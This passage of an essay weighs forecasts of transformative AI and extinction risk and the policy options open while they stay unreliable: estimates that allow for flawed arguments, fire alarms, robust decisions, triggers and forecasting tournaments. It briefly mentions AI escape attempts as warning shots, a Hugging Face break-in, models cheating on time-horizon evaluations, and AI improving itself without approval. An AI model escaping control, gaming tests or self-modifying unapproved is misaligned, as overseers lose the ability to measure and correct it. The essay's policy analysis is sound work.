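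Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found speculation that anyone might have come up with. A quarter of the AI experts had put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters had put it close to zero. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of the risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff thought that tournament participants would be less affected, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter for an estimate as low as 0.38 per cent.

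Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think that AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor only briefly mention reasons the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

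One of their reasons for suspecting exaggeration is weak. They argue that an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the high end of their range, because some scoring rules punish a near-zero forecast very severely if the event happens. But, as they acknowledge in a note, those rules reward reporting the average. Suppose a forecaster is 99 per cent sure that the risk is 0.01 per cent but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. The average is about 0.5 per cent, some 50 times their best guess. A forecaster who takes their own doubts seriously should report that average, so the higher number isn't an exaggeration.

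They also advise anyone who does use the estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because skilled forecasters had usually beaten specialists in earlier research. The tournament's first results, which the institute scored the following year, weakened the case for that advice. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the specialists had done better on AI.

Critics have questioned whether governments can do without such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, asked on AI Snake Oil how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large set of past launches to draw on. Somebody still had to decide whether to launch, and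 doing nothing was one of the options. This is a good argument for making estimates, but the estimates could still be inaccurate.

Hickman argues that words such as "negligible" are worse than numbers because people understand them so differently. People also disagree about what numbers mean. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent. But readers can at least check whether numbers are consistent, which they can't do with words such as "very unlikely". One of Hickman's own examples accidentally contains an inconsistency. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1 per cent chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. A 1 per cent chance of a one in a thousand risk is already one in 100,000, so the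 person's present estimate is at least ten times too low.

### When the reassuring argument might be wrong

Very low estimates have another problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out using the risk from particle colliders. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. The full probability is

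P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would then be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

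Most arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of containing an error. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were minor. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or because its model leaves something out. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. A second, independent argument would help, because both would have to fail.

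How much this matters depends on the estimate.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 10 | 3% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 1 in 5 | 1% | 40% |

Anyone who claims to have proved that advanced AI has only a one in a billion chance of causing extinction should therefore expect disbelief. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is much higher, so allowing for a mistake changes it only modestly, and they may already have made that allowance. Allowing for a mistake also lowers very high estimates, as the last row shows.

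Finding a flaw in an argument for safety is not in itself evidence of danger, and the formula doesn't change that. The total in the second row reaches 1 in 100 only because the risk if the reassuring argument fails is set at 1 in 10. That figure has to come from a separate argument about what AI would do, which may have flaws of its own.

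## What should be done while forecasts stay unreliable?

One response to this uncertainty is to wait until experts agree, a view Karnofsky describes with some sympathy. To an outsider, the people who discuss transformative AI look like a small, insular group who may be flattering themselves about their place in history. It seems reasonable to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

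### The case for acting without a consensus

Karnofsky first replies that there may not be time to wait for a field of experts to develop. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not exist yet, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the science to develop before cutting emissions. He also doubts that forecasting transformative AI suits an academic field, because it is more like predicting who will win an election than like studying how governments work.

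He also thinks publishing the argument is the best way to find out whether it is wrong. He and his colleagues first took vague versions of it to AI researchers and economists, but these had too little detail for anyone to refute. They then wrote technical reports and commissioned outside reviews. Perhaps the people with the best objections still find the subject too silly to discuss, but they are more likely to speak up if others start to take it seriously.

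Finally, he argues against ignoring every claim that lacks expert consensus, because anyone who does so can't be among the first to notice a real emergency. He would rather run some risk of deluding himself.

These replies support different amounts of action. The argument about time needs only a modest chance that AI will arrive soon, but that chance is part of what people dispute. The argument about refutation justifies research and publicity, not expensive restrictions. Any group that predicts the end of the world could use the last argument, so it depends heavily on Karnofsky's condition that people first search for flaws as thoroughly as they reasonably can. He also has interests to declare, since his own organisation produced many of the reports, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* discusses his later job at Anthropic.

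Simon and Vasco took up his invitation in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written for a contest to find flaws in influential arguments. They judged his forecasts reasonable but his definition of transformative AI too vague to check. They also complained that he had not explained how much weight he gave each source, and that six of the nine sources came from Open Philanthropy. They fitted curves to three of the reports, separately and combined, and got probabilities of between 11 and 42 per cent for transformative AI by 2060, compared with his 50 per cent. They thought the gap was partly because their curves were less accurate for the years between 2036 and 2100.

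Their own weights were 65 per cent for Cotra's comparison with the brain, 30 per cent for the survey of AI researchers and 5 per cent for Davidson's count of past failures. The formula behind these weights favours reports with a narrow range of dates, so greater stated uncertainty lowers a report's weight. They mainly checked whether Karnofsky's conclusion followed from the reports, which would not reveal a mistake in the reports.

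Simon and Vasco also suggested that publishing forecasts may do harm. If companies believe that powerful AI is close, they may neglect safety to get there first. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law as a precedent, since it began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry tried to keep. Simon and Vasco thought Karnofsky's essay was more likely to slow people down, because its median date of 2060 was later than the Metaculus forecast for AGI, which was then 2055. The Metaculus forecast had moved to 2040 less than nine months later.

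### Will there be a warning that everyone accepts?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argues that no later event will make it clear when to stop waiting, although people who want to wait usually assume one will. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. In later versions, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

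Yudkowsky argues that the students hesitated mainly because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects many warning signs before AGI but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because someone will always be able to explain the signs away. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

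Yudkowsky adds that the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered.

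He claims that there will be "no unmistakable sign" before AGI "that everyone knows and agrees on". The events of 2026 are a good test of this claim. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described leading AI companies as driving under a yellow flag, although they had no formal agreement to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing a movable cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They also said that OpenAI had lost ground to competitors by pausing the training of its strongest models in September.

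Yudkowsky got part of this wrong. He expected the heads of major research groups to keep mocking fears about AGI until the end, but two of the most prominent are now asking for limits. Saying that AGI may be close has clearly become more acceptable, at least inside AI companies.

But none of this is an alarm that everyone accepts. In spring 2026 the LEAP panel's median expert still expected AGI only around 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that no safety incident caused the delay. The page *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes an alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face was a warning shot. Earlier candidates for an alarm, such as mastering Go, did not convince people that AGI was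 imminent.

The claim is also hard to refute, because one respectable sceptic is enough to show that not everyone agrees. Whether people will act on a disputed warning matters more for policy. The delays show that they sometimes will, even when doing so sets them back. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so the slowdown was only partial.

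### The case against acting on weak evidence

If nobody has the expertise to say when transformative AI will come, then the people who say it will come soon don't have it either. Yudkowsky accepts this and criticises confident predictions in both directions. His historical examples have the same weakness as the story about Rutherford. For a long time people said powered flight was decades away, and for most of that time they were right.

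Acting too early can also do lasting damage. Sarma and colleagues point out that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up, so badly designed safety laws may concentrate AI in fewer hands. Rules may also block defensive uses of AI or discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. A disaster that follows from doing too little, by contrast, is easy to see and blame on someone. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by citing a catastrophe it might prevent.

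Policymakers can calculate how likely a disaster must be for a measure to be worth its cost. If a $1 billion measure would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it pays for itself on average when the chance without it is above 0.2 per cent. If the measure costs $200 billion, that chance must be above 40 per cent. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap measure but not an expensive one. If a measure makes the danger worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect restrictions on AI development would, it isn't justified however high the risk is.

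The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI's abilities can advance faster than evidence about their effects. Governments may introduce useless or harmful measures if they act early, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

Governments can avoid some of this dilemma by using different evidence for different decisions. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing security measures on what a model can do in tests, even before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can depend on what happens to jobs and wages. But a government can't create a retraining programme or a new unemployment benefit quickly, so it has to prepare them years before it knows whether it will need them.

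### Planning for a wide range of dates

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that people should plan for both early and late dates rather than choose between them. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Many of them also have a wide range in mind themselves, but this doesn't show when they give a single year.

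Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, is a good example. For AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, his most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it will take until after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential terms:

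| Period | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. He gives an 80 per cent chance that it will take between three and 100 years.

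Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to use a wide range of possible dates as an excuse to believe whichever is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to disappear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

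Ord wants governments to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because that is when they would be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. A book that would otherwise do twice as much good as the best quick project would still do 1.6 times as much in expectation.

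This calculation does not account for the possibility that a quick project is worth more now, while few people are working on the problem. Ord acknowledges this and thinks it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Long-range plans should also not depend too heavily on present conditions, since the leading companies, governments and kind of AI may be different by 2035.

A wide range of dates for transformative AI is easier to defend than a single date, but a government can't use the range alone to decide how much to spend on each possibility. Officials also have to consider what each policy would do if transformative AI came early or late.

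### Choosing a policy that doesn't fail badly

Robust decision-making lets analysts compare policies without agreeing on how likely each future is. They work out how each policy would perform in several scenarios and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. One version uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy for that scenario.

Suppose a government can start building its capacity to test AI systems now or wait for clear evidence that it needs to. The table gives invented total costs, which include the policy and any damage from being unprepared.

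| Policy | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2040 | AI arrives in 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 40 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Wait for clear evidence | 100 | 30 | 5 | 60 |

If AI arrives in 2030, preparing now still costs the government 40, because much of the work would be unfinished, but waiting costs 60 more. If AI arrives in 2060, preparing now will have cost 15 more than waiting. A government that wants to limit its worst regret should therefore prepare now.

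Probabilities can still change whether officials should wait. If transformative AI could arrive only in 2030 or 2060, waiting would be better on average as long as the chance of arrival in 2030 was below 20 per cent. Officials who trusted a forecast of 5 per cent would have good reason to wait. Limiting regret is most useful when they have no forecast they trust that much.

The method also relies on judgments about costs. If preparing for an arrival in 2060 cost more than 65 instead of 20, the largest regret from preparing would exceed 60 and the government should wait. Someone could also make almost any precaution look good by adding a terrible enough scenario. Still, people may agree more easily on what a testing laboratory costs than on when transformative AI will arrive.

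Sarma and colleagues use similar reasoning to recommend technical experts in government, independent testing of AI and international forums for coordination. These measures would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050, but strict safety requirements in the near future make most sense if it is coming soon. They compare their approach to military planning, where officers prepare for an unlikely war without first agreeing on its probability. But they admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the measures they recommend will not be ready in time.

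### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

Governments and companies can also postpone an expensive measure but commit now to the conditions that will trigger it. This makes it harder to explain away each new development. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A commitment could work similarly if people agree on the response before they face pressure to ignore the signal.

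Some proposed triggers are too vague to work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. According to the paper, it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval. An employee who clicks "approve" on a thousand changes a day might satisfy the rule's wording without understanding any of the changes.

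Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete signs, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. They want planners who see these signs to reconsider any assumption that transformative AI is far away, but they are wary of triggers that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and other tests that once seemed remarkable, without much change in policy, and nobody can foresee everything that will matter when a threshold is crossed. The drawback of only asking officials to reconsider is that they can do so and then take no action.

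Even a precise trigger can fail if people dispute the measurement. Suppose a law required outside testing of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from well below 40 hours to well above it, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was far below or far above 40 hours depending on how METR treated cheating. A worried regulator could say that both models might have reached the threshold, while their developers could say that neither had.

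The law would therefore have to say in advance who does the measuring, which figure counts, and what happens during a dispute. Using the top of the confidence interval would catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones, which might be acceptable if the delay lasted two weeks but not a year. A sensible compromise would let a disputed result trigger a short delay and require confirmation from a second group of testers for anything longer. A test that fails to produce a result shouldn't count as a pass, or developers would benefit from models that are hard to test.

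A company can avoid disputes over how to measure a model's danger by applying the same rule to every new model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Anthropic has also postponed training a new model and said it will extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, so it will be judging its own progress.

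According to UA.News, Amodei thinks only a law can make all companies comply. His proposals include testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and giving independent experts the same access as employees. These measures would address the problem of companies judging themselves. They might also suit a large company better than its smaller rivals, and he proposed them 11 days after Anthropic began selling shares to the public.

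### Can forecasters become more reliable?

Better forecasts would improve all these methods. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate scores for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers could then give more weight to people with good records. They could also ask researchers what AI will definitely not be able to do in two years, as Yudkowsky asked the panel, and publish the answers.

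The review also recommends that independent teams rebuild influential models such as Cotra's to find out which assumptions determine the predicted date. Other teams would look for ways the models could fail. Economists and historians would take part, because computer scientists have little training in how technologies spread. AI companies would keep standardized records of how much of their research AI does, which they could later share with regulators.

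Sarma and colleagues want testing organisations to be independent of the companies they test. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. RAND has an interest here too, since the review lists it among the organisations whose testing work deserves more funding.

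They would also like forecasters to answer more conditional questions. A minister deciding how to respond to a possible event would find it more useful to hear that its chance is 20 per cent under present policy and 12 per cent with mandatory testing than to hear only the first figure. As with the LEAP panel's conditional forecasts, though, organisers could score only the forecasts for the policy that the government adopted.

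Short-range tournaments would give forecasters some of the practice and feedback they now lack, though the skills they gain may not carry over to forecasting AGI. They would also learn slowly, since someone who began in 2027 and answered only two-year questions would have results from just five separate periods by 2037.

Organisers could at least test whether forecasting skill carries over to longer periods. They could ask the same people for forecasts 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, and later five years ahead, and check who stays among the most accurate. If the best forecasters at six months were no better than average at two years, there would be little reason to trust their forecasts for 2050. If they stayed ahead, their longer forecasts would deserve more weight, but some doubt would remain because transformative AI may depend on causes that none of the earlier questions involved.

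How much this matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, forecasters will be able to address it directly in a two-year tournament starting in 2028, but with very little practice beforehand. If it is decades away, they can build up a long record, but for most of that time the event will be much further ahead than anything they have been tested on.
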